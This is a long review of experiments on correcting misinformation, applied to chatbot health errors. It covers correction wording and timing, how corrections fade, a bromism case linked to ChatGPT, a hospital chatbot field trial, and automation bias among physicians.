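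These fractions are approximate, since most experiments contributed to only one side of the calculation. Simmons advises against citing his averages because the studies behind them differ so much. The same caution applies to chatbot errors, which range from a wrong fact about spinach to a dangerous drug combination.

### Naming the error and filling the gap

A correction can fail completely if it is too vague. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* compared four corrections with no correction in an experiment with about 200 people. The corrections either named the error directly or only alluded to it, and either supplied an alternative explanation or didn't. The table shows how many fewer references to the misinformation people given each correction made, on average, than people given none.

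| | With an alternative | Without an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Names the error | 2.53 fewer | 1.92 fewer |
| Only alludes to it | 2.51 fewer | no difference |

A vague correction that offers no alternative to the false claim works no better than no correction. Facebook's first COVID-19 notices were vague in much this way because they did not identify the false post. A chatbot's correction would also be vague if it said only that "some of what I told you earlier may be inaccurate."

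A correction has some effect if it only names the error, and it seems to have more if it also supplies an alternative. This fits the explanation that people keep using an error when removing it leaves a gap. A recent meta-analysis found that fact-checking and alternative explanations each modestly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which are an extreme case of beliefs that explain things (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*). In the supplement case, the gap is practical, because the woman still can't sleep if the chatbot tells her only that the combination is unsafe.

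### Explaining more

The evidence that longer explanations help is mixed. The 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín found that detailed corrections of science claims worked better than brief ones. But *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2021) found that neither adding an explanation to a correction on social media nor hedging it made much difference.

The kind of detail in a correction may matter more than the amount. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) tested explanations of how an error arose. In their study, 365 people read about the warehouse fire in a series of tweets. One group read no correction, and a second read only that the report of paint and gas was false. A third also read that the report was an honest mistake, and a fourth that someone had lied. People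 who read no correction blamed the paint and gas about three times as often as people in any corrected group, and the effects of the three corrections did not differ detectably.

Connor Desai and Reimers repeated the experiment with 158 people and added a story about a van crash, in which an early report wrongly said that the driver had been drinking. Again, explaining the mistake or lie had no detectable benefit, but with only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate one. The correction's effect depended much more on the story than on the wording. Uncorrected people repeated the error 11 to 19 times as often as corrected people in the van story, versus 2 to 3.5 times as often in the warehouse story. They suggest several possible reasons for this difference but could not test them.

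A correction that explains what a supplement does to a user's drug gives her a reason to think differently about the supplement, and she can use that reason later, for example when a friend mentions bruises. If the chatbot says only that it misread her question, she learns about its mistake but nothing new about the supplement.

No study seems to have compared a general debunking with a point-by-point refutation of the same AI text. The chatbot that Costello and colleagues used to correct conspiracy arguments rebutted each false claim and removed more than the whole initial effect, while Spearing and colleagues' short general debunking removed less than half. But the two studies differed in many other ways, including a notice that the earlier AI had been misleading people, so comparing them doesn't show much.

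### The order of truth and myth

Fact-checkers have argued over whether to state the myth or the truth first. A popular recommendation is the "truth sandwich", which states the truth, then the myth, then the truth again. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared closely related formats in four experiments, but did not test the sandwich itself.

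In one experiment, 588 Americans read an article that cast doubt on climate science, then a correction that put the myth first, put the fact first or gave only the facts. The three formats worked equally well on general beliefs about climate change. But people who read the myth first estimated that 77% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, compared with about 88% for the other formats. That result came from a single question, and an experiment with 1,002 students on an online climate course found no difference between putting the myth first and putting the fact first.

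The other two experiments used common myths about alcohol, flu, the brain, hypnosis and animals. For the myth that alcohol promotes sleep, the correction explained that drinking before bed disrupts sleep later in the night. One inference question was whether people would warn an insomniac friend who planned to drink two glasses of wine at bedtime. In an immediate test of 99 people, every correction format reduced belief in the myths compared with no correction, and none did detectably better than the standard format, which states the myth first.

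When Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested 197 students one or three weeks after a correction, putting the myth first worked slightly better than putting the fact first. Their fact-first format ended with the myth, unlike a truth sandwich, which returns to the fact, so this result isn't evidence against the sandwich. They conclude that fact-checkers should worry less about format and more about reaching the people who hold the false belief.

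### Conceding a point, and tone

A two-sided correction acknowledges the case for the false claim before rebutting it. Xu and colleagues compared two versions of a correction about flu vaccination in pregnancy. One presented only evidence that the vaccine is safe, and the other first acknowledged common worries about it. Agreement that the vaccine is safe was slightly higher after the two-sided version, averaging 5.65 out of 7 compared with 5.34 after the one-sided version.

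The gap was 0.47 points when the correction carried the chatbot's name and 0.15 when it carried the health authority's, but the difference between those gaps could be due to chance. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) reviews other experiments on chatbots that correct health misinformation. In one set, chatbots did better with two-sided messages, rational arguments, explicit conclusions and stronger appeals to fear. In another experiment, messages with numbers worked better from AI, and stories worked better from medical experts.

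Tone seems to matter little. *AI Can Correct but Not Convince* found that emotional and neutral TikTok-style debunking videos reduced belief in health myths about equally. But presenting a correction as one side of an argument can weaken it. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits and More Effective When Labelled as a Fact-Check* found that corrections worked better when they were labelled as fact-checks than when they described a scientific disagreement. A chatbot that says "experts have different views" about a well-established interaction would therefore be less accurate and probably less persuasive.

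### Discrediting the source afterwards

*Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) tested discrediting a particular source straight after it made a false claim, whereas Spearing and colleagues discredited AI in general before people read the article. The 292 American participants read five invented news articles, each in a different version. In one article, a health researcher said that a blood-pressure drug called Cendexyl also treats menopause symptoms. Depending on the version, a gynaecologist then called the claim false, revealed that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's maker, or did both. The table shows how much people relied on the false claims afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 10.

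| Version of the article | Reliance on the false claim | Reversal fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Without the claim (baseline) | 4.11 | |
| Claim left uncorrected | 6.87 | 0 |
| Source discredited | 5.17 | 0.62 |
| Claim corrected | 4.62 | 0.82 |
| Both | 4.17 | 0.98 |

Discrediting the source removed most of the effect without any argument about the drug, Cendexyl. But every version of the correction also told readers to disregard the claim, which amounts to a retraction, so the study didn't test discrediting the source on its own. The articles were also fictional, so readers had no earlier beliefs about Cendexyl to defend.

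A poor record is a more usual reason to doubt a chatbot than a hidden payment from a drug maker. Ecker and colleagues tested the effect of a poor record in a second experiment with 564 people. Telling readers that a person had a history of false claims removed about 70% of the initial effect, and saying the same of a magazine or other outlet removed about 58%. A chatbot may seem like either a person or an outlet. In both cases, people also became less willing to believe new claims from the discredited source. When that source was a person, average belief in new claims fell from 5.86 to 4.10 out of 10.

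Trusting the chatbot less on other questions would help people if it is as unreliable on those as it was on this one, but would harm them if it isn't. A narrower warning, such as "I am often wrong about drug interactions", could limit the harm, but only if it is true and people remember which subject it covered.

### Whether a correction can make things worse

Some researchers have worried that corrections could backfire, with a reversal fraction below 0. One source of this worry was an unpublished experiment in which a leaflet of myths and facts about vaccines left readers with worse attitudes to vaccination half an hour later than a control group. The proposed reason was that the leaflet had made the myths familiar. Many guides then advised people not to repeat a myth when correcting it.

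Later research has mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) tried to replicate a 2017 study that had reported backfire from vaccine corrections, and found no backfire from either familiarity or fear. In the experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues that included an uncorrected group, every correction that repeated the myth reduced belief in it, even three weeks later. The eye-tracking study by Wong and colleagues is consistent with these results. A chatbot can therefore safely repeat the claim it is retracting.

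Part of the confusion about backfire comes from how the word is used. Chan and Albarracín write that a negative value on their combined measure would signal backfire, but it would mean only that the correction had removed less of the error's influence than it left, a reversal fraction below about 0.5. By that definition, a correction that removed 40% of an error's effect could count as a backfire.

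There is some evidence for a different side effect, which is that corrections can make people doubt true statements. When Swire-Thompson and colleagues corrected three myths on a topic without affirming any facts, people became less likely to believe true statements on that topic than if they had read nothing. Swire-Thompson's team suspects that this came partly from the test, since people who have just read three myths may expect the next statement to be false too. If the effect is real, someone whose chatbot retracts one claim about supplements may start to doubt accurate ones, unless the chatbot also says which of its advice still stands.

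### AI debunking against labels and nudges

Writing a specific correction takes more effort than attaching a label, but AI makes it much easier. *Label, Debunk, or Nudge?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared three uses of AI against health misinformation. In two, the AI acted as a judge, labelling the misinformation or debunking it. In the third, it acted as an assistant, nudging people but leaving the decision to them.

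Debunking and labelling reduced the credibility of the misinformation by similar amounts, whether or not people enjoyed thinking hard. Nudging worked better for people who like to feel in control, apparently because it left them feeling more independent. With only 123 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage for debunking. It measured how credible the misinformation seemed, which a label could lower without changing how people later reason about the subject.

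The result is consistent with the failure of ChatGPT's disclaimer in Spearing and colleagues' experiment. A label is a verdict on a particular message, but the disclaimer applies to every answer, right or wrong, so it gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

### A weak and a strong correction

The woman's chatbot could take back its answer about her sleep supplement with a message like this:

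> I'm sorry for any confusion. My earlier answer may not have been fully accurate, and views on this differ. AI can make mistakes, so it's best to check important health information with a professional.

Or it could write:

> I told you earlier that your sleep supplement is safe with your blood thinner. That was wrong. Do not take them together, because the supplement can strengthen the drug's effect and cause bleeding. Many people take it without trouble, but they are not on a blood thinner. I can be wrong about drug interactions, so please check this with your pharmacist, who can also suggest a sleep aid that is safe with your blood thinner. If you have already taken any, call your pharmacist or doctor today, and get urgent help for bleeding that does not stop.

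The weak message never names the supplement and gives no reason to think the combination is dangerous, though it sounds responsible. There is some evidence for each feature of the strong message except the last.

| Feature of the strong correction | Evidence for it | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names the error | A vague correction with no alternative had no effect in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* | One experiment, not about AI |
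| Says plainly that it was wrong | Corrections worked better as fact-checks than as scientific disagreements | Hedging made little difference in Martel and colleagues' study |
| Explains the danger | A specific debunking removed 0.43 of an AI article's effect, and a disclaimer about 0.10 in a separate experiment | Economics, and wide ranges |
| Concedes that many people take it safely | Two-sided corrections scored 0.3 points higher out of 7 in Xu and colleagues' study | A health topic, but a small effect |
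| Offers another route to sleep | Adding an alternative cut references to an error by 2.53, compared with 1.92 without one | The alternatives were explanations, not treatments |
| Admits that the chatbot can be wrong about interactions | Discrediting the source added to a correction in Spearing and colleagues' and Ecker and colleagues' studies | Nobody had a source discredit itself |
| Says what to do if she has taken some | None from correction experiments | Included for her safety |

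The strong message doesn't explain how the chatbot came to make the mistake, because such explanations added nothing in Connor Desai and Reimers's experiments. Nobody has tested the two messages against each other, and the gains in the table can't simply be added. In Ecker and colleagues' first experiment, correcting the claim removed 0.82 of its effect and discrediting the source removed 0.62, but doing both removed 0.98.

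## When the correction comes and how long it lasts

In most of the experiments described so far, people read the correction within minutes of the error and answered questions minutes after that. Outside the laboratory, both gaps can be much longer. The woman with the sleep supplement might get her correction in the same chat, or a week later from a pharmacist. She might need it a month after that, when the bottle runs out and she decides whether to buy another. Researchers know far more about the effect of the second gap than the first.

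### From the wrong answer to the correction

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed 2,683 people 36 headlines from social media, half of them false. Depending on their group, people saw the word "true" or "false" just before each headline, alongside it, or just after rating its accuracy. A control group saw no verdicts. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without verdicts. Verdicts given just after the first rating had cut misjudgements by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for verdicts shown alongside. Verdicts given beforehand made little difference.

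Brashier and colleagues think that a verdict given after a judgement works as feedback, like the right answers in the quiz experiments. But much of the advantage of giving verdicts afterwards came from true headlines. For false headlines alone, verdicts given afterwards lowered belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and verdicts shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, a gap that could be due to chance. The experiment supports correcting an error once someone has taken it in, but the later verdicts came seconds after the judgement, so it didn't test what happens when an error goes uncorrected for a week.

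Not every study finds that correcting a false claim afterwards works better than correcting it in advance. In *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, a World Health Organization graphic reduced the belief that a hot bath raises body temperature about equally whether people saw it before or after a false post.

Only a few experiments have left an error uncorrected for days. Rich and Zaragoza (2020), in *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories*, gave people the correction either minutes after the error or two days later, and found no evidence that the delay mattered. Jia (2024), in *The effect of correction timing on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, cites another experiment with the same result for a two-day delay. In her own experiment, 86 students read short stories containing an error and received the correction at once, after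 a day or after a week. When the correction supplied an alternative explanation, students who had waited a week relied on the error more in their reasoning than the other two groups did. When it came from an authority instead, students who had waited a week relied on the error more than those who had waited a day, but not detectably more than those corrected at once.

Jia had only 25 to 31 students in each group and no uncorrected group, so it is uncertain how much waiting a week weakens a correction. But a meta-analysis of 32 studies, Walter and Tukachinsky's (2020) *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, also found that corrections worked less well after a time lag. They also worked less well when people had encountered the error several times before the correction.

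The second finding may matter more for a chatbot error that someone discovers a week later. In that week, the woman may have asked the chatbot again, reread its answer or told her friend about it. She may also have taken the supplement every night without noticing any harm, which would seem to confirm that it was safe. None of the experiments includes this kind of experience, so delaying a correction probably does more harm than their results suggest. A late correction would also need to quote the original answer, since she may not remember it exactly.

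Because corrections fade, a late one can look better than an early one on a particular day. Jia tested her students straight after the correction, whenever it came, so it was fresh for all of them. If the woman is going to decide about a new bottle on the 30th of the month, she may remember a correction from the 28th better than one from the 1st. It still makes sense to correct her early, since she would otherwise be taking the supplement in the meantime, and to repeat the correction near the decision.

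### How quickly corrections fade

Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, followed 6,983 American adults in two experiments on political claims. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts*, people in the first experiment saw fact-checked claims about politicians, some true and some false, and rated their beliefs immediately and again two weeks later. The second experiment used two misleading claims, that Donald Trump planned to cut Medicare and that Kamala Harris wanted to take funding from the police. The researchers also randomly varied the wait before the next measurement so that they could trace the decline over time.

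The fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effect weakened after about five to seven days and had largely disappeared within two weeks. Political claims may be unusually hard to correct for long, because people keep hearing them from the side that benefits.

Eight earlier experiments, run with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election, showed a similar pattern after the researchers corrected their calculations. The published article reported that 66% of a fact-check's effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* replaces these figures with 48.9% and 34.3%. The 34.3% figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, with a range from −7% to 76%. It averages six corrections, of which only one still had a detectable effect. That effect had barely faded, while the other five had more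 or less disappeared.

Corrections of health claims seem to follow the same course. Porter and colleagues resurveyed people in seven of their ten countries two weeks after the COVID-19 vaccine fact-checks and found that 39% of the original gain in accuracy remained, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). In panel surveys in the United States and Britain during the pandemic, fact-checks on myths such as antibiotics curing COVID-19 reduced belief immediately, but the improvement was gone by the next survey.

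### The error can fade too

An error's effect may fade along with its correction's, so a correction that keeps a third of its effect doesn't necessarily leave a person two-thirds of the way back to the error. In the hypothetical study of blood-thinner users, people rated the supplement's safety at 40 without the chatbot's answer, 70 after it and 52 after the correction, which lowered the rating by 18 points. If 34.3% of that reduction remains after two weeks, it is about 6 points, and the reversal fraction depends on how much of the error's original 30-point effect also remains.

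| Time and condition | Uncorrected group | Corrected group | Reversal fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the correction | 70 | 52 | 0.60 |
| Two weeks later, error has not faded | 70 | 64 | 0.21 |
| Two weeks later, half of the error's effect is left | 55 | 49 | 0.41 |
| Two weeks later, error has faded as much as the correction | 50 | 44 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the fraction is the same as on the first day, although the corrected group is now much closer to the baseline. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to leave one group uncorrected until the second measurement, which is ethically difficult in health research.

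*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* gives some evidence that the effects of misinformation outlast those of corrections. Its second experiment, with about 600 people, varied whether people saw the misinformation and whether they read a correction. In the group tested immediately, the correction accounted for 49% of the relevant variation in people's reliance on the misinformation, and the misinformation for 43%. In the group tested after a delay, the figures were 7% and 15%. Measured by differences between averages, roughly 30% of the correction's effect and about half of the misinformation's survived the delay, which is closest to the third row of the table.

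For errors made by an AI system, researchers have mostly measured the effect of a correction only soon after it was given. Sen and Lee tested their participants in the same session, Spearing and colleagues after a one-minute puzzle, and Costello and colleagues straight after the correction, which more than reversed the chatbot's effect. The robbery experiment tested people a week later, but nobody had corrected their false memories.

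Experiments on political persuasion show how long an AI's influence can last when nobody corrects it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on British adults' opinions remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Both papers measured political opinions, which people don't usually act on every day. A mistaken belief about a drug may fade much more slowly if it has become part of a daily routine.

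### Forgotten, or only out of mind

People could return to an error because they have forgotten the correction, or because they remember it but don't think of it when it matters. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, tested the first possibility. They asked 612 Americans to rate 16 myths and 16 facts, including the claim that mercury in vaccines can cause harm. About two-thirds of the participants then read whether each statement was true or false, with a source and a short explanation. They rated the statements again immediately afterward and a month later, and each time said whether the researchers had told them each statement was true or false.

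People believed 11.7% of the corrected myths immediately after the correction and 27.4% a month later. The share of cases in which they remembered the correction but rejected it hardly changed (7.0% and 6.2%), while the share in which they believed the myth and thought the researchers had called it true rose from 4.1% to 15.6%. For a set of eight myths, about half of the drop in belief reversed within the month.

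The researchers estimate that memory explained 66% of the differences between people in how far their beliefs slipped back. That may be too high, because someone who has forgotten what the researchers told her may guess that they called a statement true if she finds it plausible. Her belief would then be shaping her answer about what she remembers. Still, the main result is hard to explain as stubbornness, since 78% of the people who remembered a myth as true after a month had remembered it correctly on the first day.

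Chae and colleagues favour the second possibility. Their research group's summary, Yonsei Comm SSK's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), explains that people don't necessarily forget the truth, but it is no longer "top of mind" when they need it. Rich and Zaragoza's three experiments fit this, since belief in the error rose over the two days after a correction even though people still remembered the correction. Both accounts may be right, as the correction may become harder to recall within days and many people may forget it altogether within weeks.

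If the woman with the supplement remembers the correction but isn't thinking of it, a question from her pharmacist such as "Are you taking anything for sleep?" might be enough to bring it back. If she has forgotten it, she needs to hear the explanation again. Older people may be more likely to forget. *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2017) found that people over 65 were worse at retaining a correction, and many people who take blood thinners are that old. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found no link with age, but only four of their participants were over 65.

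### Conversations with AI that last longer

Some conversations with AI have had longer-lasting effects than these fact-checks. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, describe an earlier experiment by Costello and colleagues in which people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory and a chatbot answered their specific reasons with evidence. Belief fell by 22%, and the drop lasted. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people either discussed a common myth with an AI tutor or read a textbook-style passage about it. Two months later, both groups still had more accurate beliefs than a control group, but the tutor had lost much of its initial lead over the textbook.

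The strongest evidence of a lasting effect is about an attitude rather than a factual belief. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they could be wrong, and the effect was the same size 14 days later.

Conversation alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the political conversations with AI lost most of their effect within a month. Whether the person learns why the claim is wrong may matter more. When Costello and colleagues told their chatbot to persuade people without giving counterevidence, the effect on conspiracy beliefs disappeared. Swire and colleagues found that corrections with more explanatory detail produced more lasting change. A person who understands why a claim is wrong can work it out again without having to remember that it was labeled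 "false". The textbook in the tutoring experiment also gave explanations, which could be why its smaller effect held up well.

The subject probably matters too, because people may seldom come across a conspiracy theory after giving it up but hear political claims every day. In the conspiracy experiments, participants also began by giving their reasons for the belief, so the chatbot could address those reasons. A correction of a chatbot's health error could do the same by asking why the user found the first answer convincing. If the woman assumed that herbal products are harmless, a correction that deals only with this supplement would leave that assumption in place.

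Even a lasting correction may not help with the next error. Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether headlines with pictures were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items without help. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on new items straight after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they caught fewer fakes.

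The results support the title's claim that the conversations built no lasting skill. They don't show that the chatbot damaged people's skills, because every participant used it, and tiredness or boredom over three sessions could have produced the same decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had talked to the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers also removed the items that their system judged wrongly, so people had no opportunity to learn when to doubt it. A health chatbot's self-correction at least shows users a real mistake, but nobody has tested whether that makes them better at noticing the next one.

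### Reminders and repetition

In the second experiment by Chae and colleagues, some people received reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate, without repeating the fact-check. The reminders kept the effect going for up to two weeks. This is the best evidence that people still remembered the correction, since a reminder with no new information could hardly restore something they had lost.

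Repeating the correction has had mixed results. *One Dose Is Not Enough* gave 468 British adults infographics debunking ten COVID-19 myths, then messages that supported five of the myths and corrected the other five again. The improvement from the infographics shrank for the myths that the messages supported and held for those they corrected, but the whole experiment took place in a single session. *Do Corrective Effects Last?*, an experiment on beliefs about immigration, detected effects for up to four weeks and found that the effects of repeated corrections lasted longer. The American and British surveys on COVID-19 myths found no such benefit. People who had read the same fact-checks in two surveys did no better later than people who had read them once.

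*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* found that corrections improve beliefs most when people recognise that they concern something already corrected, so a reminder may work best if it makes clear what was corrected. "Last month I told you this supplement was safe with your blood thinner, and that was wrong" would do this, but "Always check health information" would not.

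A chatbot that keeps a record of past conversations could time a correction better than a fact-checker can. It could repeat the correction when the woman next asks about sleep, her dose or a bruise, since she is likely to remember the old answer then. It could not help when she is in a shop holding the bottle and has no reason to ask anything.

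## From corrected beliefs to health choices

Even if the woman remembers the correction in the shop, she may still buy the supplement, because her beliefs about it are only one of the things that affect her decision.

Sometimes a correction changes a belief too little to change the choice that depends on it. In the hypothetical study of people on blood thinners, the average safety rating was 40 without the chatbot's answer, 70 after it and 52 after the correction, a reversal fraction of 0.6. Suppose the woman's ratings match these averages and she takes the supplement whenever she rates it above 50. She would not take it at 40, but she would at 70 and still would at 52. The correction has removed 60% of the error's effect on her belief but none of its effect on her choice. If it had lowered her rating by three more points, she would not have taken the supplement. The effect on belief is therefore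 a poor guide to the effect on behaviour unless we know how close people are to making a different choice.

Feelings can also persist after people stop believing the claim that produced them. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) found that false claims about politicians still damaged people's opinions of them after a correction had convinced people the claims were untrue. In the experiment on HPV vaccine posts, parents who saw the bot's correction had more accurate beliefs than the control group but the same overall attitude to the vaccine. The woman could accept that the supplement is dangerous with her drug and still think of it as the gentle, natural option.

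She may also have already bought the supplement and started taking it every night when she brushes her teeth, without thinking about whether it is safe. Stopping would mean admitting that she took a risk and, if the supplement helps her sleep, losing that benefit. These obstacles are plausible, but the experiments on AI health errors have not tested them, because their participants had not yet acted on the wrong answers.

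### When the harm has already happened

A correction can't undo what an error has already done to someone's body. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases, describes an example. A man who had read about the dangers of table salt was surprised to find advice only about cutting sodium, not chloride. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

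He came to the emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him, and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. He had been avoiding chloride, but his blood test seemed to show too much of it because large amounts of bromide register as chloride on the laboratory's test. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. Doctors gave him fluids and an antipsychotic drug, and he recovered over a three-week stay. Two weeks after he left, he was stable without the drug.

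Bromide builds up in the body with long use, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. The value of a correction would therefore have depended on when the man received it. Before he ordered the bromide, a correction could have prevented all the harm. Six weeks later, it could have stopped him from taking more, but the bromide already in his body would have remained for a time. By the time he reached the hospital, he distrusted even the water that staff offered him and might not have believed a correction. The harm was not permanent, but even if his reversal fraction for belief is 1 today, he still went through weeks of it.

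It is also unclear what a correction should have retracted, because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. If the man received a similar answer, the error was the missing warning not to eat bromide, and retracting the claim about substitution would have been wrong.

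### How one conversation changes a medical visit

One man's story cannot show how often AI advice changes what people do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, measured this in a field experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. For a month in the summer of 2025, patients booked appointments online with 117 doctors the researchers had picked at random. A random half of these bookings came with a link to a medical chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. The researchers compared hospital records for 11,666 completed visits.

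The chatbot was far more cautious about medicines than about tests. It attached warnings to 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without any reservation 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. For example, patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58% of its replies. Six other widely used models showed the same pattern when the researchers gave them the patients' opening messages. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of legal liability, since a company is more likely to be blamed for a bad drug recommendation than for an unnecessary test.

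The visits changed in the direction of the advice. About 87% of visits ended with a prescription and 23% included a test. The table shows the chatbot's effect in percentage points.

| Outcome | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect on patients who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
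| Return to the hospital within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

The last column is about six times larger because patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had a link. Dividing 4.6 by 0.171 gives 27. The calculation assumes that the link made no difference to patients who ignored it. The result applies only to patients who accept such an offer, who were more often young, male and employed. The effect on return visits was only marginally significant.

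Nobody in this experiment acted on the chatbot's advice alone, because a doctor still had to write the prescription or order the test. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere, and largely absent among those who thought patients should strictly follow their doctor. Doctors in the second group might stop a chatbot's error from becoming a treatment, but they would also block good advice.

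The experiment included no planted error and no correction, so it gives no reversal fraction. Overprescribing is common in Chinese hospitals, so some of the changes may have been improvements. But the experiment shows that a single conversation can change real medical decisions. When Chen and colleagues followed the same patients over the next few months, the drop in prescribing had faded, but testing was still 1.6 points higher. They call this evidence only suggestive.

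It also shows that intentions can be a poor guide to behaviour. Patients offered the chatbot said they were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice, but records showed no material change in whether they bought the medicines or completed the tests the doctor had ordered. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and fewer in the chatbot group than in the others, so the difference in intentions may partly reflect who replied.

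### Doctors who follow a wrong suggestion

Doctors can also carry an AI error into a decision by accepting a machine's recommendation without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions and ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

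| Measure | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures average over cases with and without errors. If the three sound suggestions helped both groups equally, the whole gap in first-choice diagnoses came from the three cases with errors, where it would have been about 29 points before adjustment. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed suggestions left physicians worse off than no suggestions at all. It also didn't test a correction, because no one told the physicians about the errors and let them revise their diagnoses. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial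 with 72 physicians, tested a way to make physicians more careful beforehand.

Experience only partly protects against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

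Wrong AI advice also changed some specialists' minds after they had made their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in view. Wrong advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of about 7%. This rate isn't comparable with the fall in the radiologists' accuracy, because it counts only reversals of correct judgements, and AI support improved the pathologists' performance overall. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

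### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

People who repeatedly follow a wrong suggestion may keep making the same mistake after the suggestions stop. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this in three experiments with a simulated diagnosis task. Participants judged whether tissue samples, shown as squares of 2,500 dark and light cells, came from patients with an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and for the other half it was negative. Everyone practised first, and people without AI made few errors.

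In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples. Half of them saw a label, "positive" or "negative", above each sample and believed an AI had supplied it. The label was right for 50 samples but wrong for the ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells. On those ten, the students who saw labels made 2.21 errors on average, and the students who didn't made 0.69. The wrong labels appeared only after the first ten samples, to give the students time to trust the system.

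The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone classified without AI. While the AI was on, people who saw its labels misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% in the group without AI. After the AI was removed, the rates were 18% and 5%. The AI's influence also extended to five new samples that had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was correct. People who had worked with the AI put an average of 2.91 of these in the category it had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.15 in the other group.

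In their third experiment, Vicente and Matute tested whether practice without the AI would protect people. First, 98 people classified 40 samples with the AI and then 40 without it, while a second group of 99 did the reverse. Practicing first did not protect the second group, whose error rate on the critical samples rose from 7% without the AI to 37% with it. The first group's error rate on these samples was 37% with the AI and still 33% without it.

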